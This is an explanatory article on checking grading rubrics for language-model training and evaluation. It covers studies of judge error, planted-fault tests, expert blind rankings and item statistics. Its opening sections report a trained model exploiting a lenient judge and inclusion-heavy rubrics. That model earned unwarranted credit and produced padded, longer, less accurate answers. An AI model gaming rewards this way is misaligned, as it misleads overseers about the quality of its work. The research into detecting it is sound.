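Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with a separate rubric for each question. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics. Since the answers and rubrics were the same, any difference between the panel's verdicts and the training judge's must come from the judges. The panel also compared answers without the rubrics. If it chooses a different answer when the rubric is removed, the rubric probably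 leaves out or overvalues something.

To track judge error, the researchers looked at the items for which the model had only just started to earn credit. They calculated what share of that new credit all three panel members rejected, weighted by points:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

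By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel considered most of the model's new credit undeserved. An ordinary agreement test would have given little sign of this. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 against medical experts' verdicts on other answers, and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training as GPT-OSS-120B did. A judge that is good enough for comparing finished models may therefore be a poor source of rewards.

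The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Of the 53,447 wrong credits, 36% were for answers that met only part of an item, 35% were for points the answer had not stated, and 29% were for related but different points. Splitting items that contain two claims should help with the partial matches, which are the largest group.

Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in medical training did not solve the other problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

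Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the content of the rubrics. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the points, while items about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of items about errors or unwanted content that it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

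HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to errors and unwanted content, at 22.5% of the total. The researchers compared the same two models on HealthBench questions and looked at cases where the panel had a clear winner both with and without the rubric. In 33% of these cases, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, compared with 70% on the original questions. This fits their explanation, but HealthBench also differs in that physicians wrote its rubrics and the model had not trained on them.

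However, the comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral, because the panel in effect had general criteria that counted against the trained model's style. The researchers instructed it to rate conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No people compared the answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which found a similar decline in medical answers, shows that the result depends on the field. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table gives how often each preferred the untrained model:

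| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing much better after training on rubrics. On science, one judge rated the answers better and the other rated them worse, which is a good reason not to treat any judge's overall preference as the truth.

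That paper attributes the problem to adding up points, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing penalties. Both explanations could be right. The first paper's full remedy groups the items and gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points, but it recovered only about 38% of the loss on the physician criteria.

Other researchers have tried to close the gap without writing more items. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines the rubric score with a measure of whether the answer's content is correct and called for, so padding is penalized even if no item mentions it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the same rubric but scores answers on a random selection of its items during training.

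### Blind rankings by experts

The most direct way to check a rubric is to have experts rank the answers without seeing the rubric or the scores, then compare their ranking with the rubric's. If they often prefer lower-scoring answers, their reasons may reveal an item missing from the rubric.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring against direct comparison with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. On each task, a lawyer either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, never both. The answer intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons but came out ahead only 54.2% of the time under rubric scoring, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, the average correlation with the intended order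 was 0.908 for direct comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Direct comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Most of the rubric items did not separate better answers from worse ones. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, answers of different quality earned the same number of points on an item.

But the better answers were usually longer, and lawyers may prefer longer answers. In a further 300 comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. If that applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have picked the better answer only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly more often than the rubric did. In law, though, a longer answer may be more thorough. A benchmark's author should therefore include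 some pairs of similar length before blaming the rubric for a mismatch.

### Planted faults

A cheaper check is to take a good answer, change one thing and see whether the score moves as it should. Here is how the rubric for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge handles five changes to an answer that scores 12:

| Change | What should happen | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Blame resonance instead of flutter | A large fall | 0 |
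| Delete the explanation of where the energy came from | A fall | 9 |
| Add three paragraphs about other bridges | No rise | 12 |
| Claim that the bridge was made of wood | A fall | 12 |
| Argue well for the structural explanation instead of flutter | Little or no fall | 4 |

The rubric handles the first three changes correctly and the last two badly. Fixing one of those failures would require an item on false claims, and fixing the other would require an alternative to the flutter item.

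*Mubric* (2026) automates this check. In one example, it replaces a correct statement about bitterness in a tahini recipe with a false one. It counts the fault as detected if the score falls by at least 8 points overall or 2 points on any one item, and it refines the rubric using the faults that the rubric misses. Nagl's proposed tests for legal graders include citing an invented legal authority, which should not earn points, and paraphrasing an answer, which should not change the score.

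Planted faults can also test the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) deletes the passage that earned credit for a rubric item and has the judge regrade the answer. If the judge still gives credit, it had not based the credit on that passage alone and may be crediting content that isn't there.

The same idea works for checking human reviewers, who may approve any rubric item that sounds sensible. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) mixes a rubric's real items with decoys, such as generic statements about quality and items from a neighbouring subject, and has language models rate them. Human reviewers could do the same. If they rate the decoys as highly as the real items, their approval is weak evidence that the rubric is good.

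### Items that every answer passes

Test designers routinely check whether each question helps tell strong candidates from weak ones. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) gives typical thresholds. Between 30% and 90% of students should get a question right, and their results on it should correlate at least 0.2 with their scores on the rest of the test. A rubric's author can calculate the same two figures for each rubric item, but needs a few dozen answers to the question, since a correlation across four or five is mostly noise.

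The statistical theory behind these rules assigns each item an amount of information. If a share $p$ of answers meet the item, and $a$ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, the information is

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

For a given $a$, an item that 95% of answers meet provides about a fifth as much information as one that half of them meet, and an item that every answer meets provides none.

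Such items also make agreement look better than it is, because judges and people rarely disagree about them. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, filtered its rubric items to separate models more clearly. The spread between the models' scores grew from 33.3 to 48.9 points, and three judges ranked all 16 models in the same order, even though the share of items on which the judges were unanimous fell from 87.6% to 83.8%.

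An essential safety item that every current model passes can still stay in the rubric, apart from the score, as a minimum requirement.

Items that nearly every answer fails need a different check, since the item itself may be wrong. *RubricCraft* (2026) tests rubrics for spreadsheet tasks by comparing them with attempts by models from three families. Agents reviewed 19 rubrics that the method had changed because of disagreements with these attempts, and found that the reference solution had been wrong in 11 cases. But four changes made the rubric worse, some by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. A person should therefore look at the item before changing it.

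These statistics describe only the items already in the rubric, so they cannot reveal a requirement that it leaves out. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which applies similar checks to rubrics for search results, acknowledges that a rubric can pass them all and still miss part of what makes a result relevant. The paper therefore also compares its scores with human judgments.
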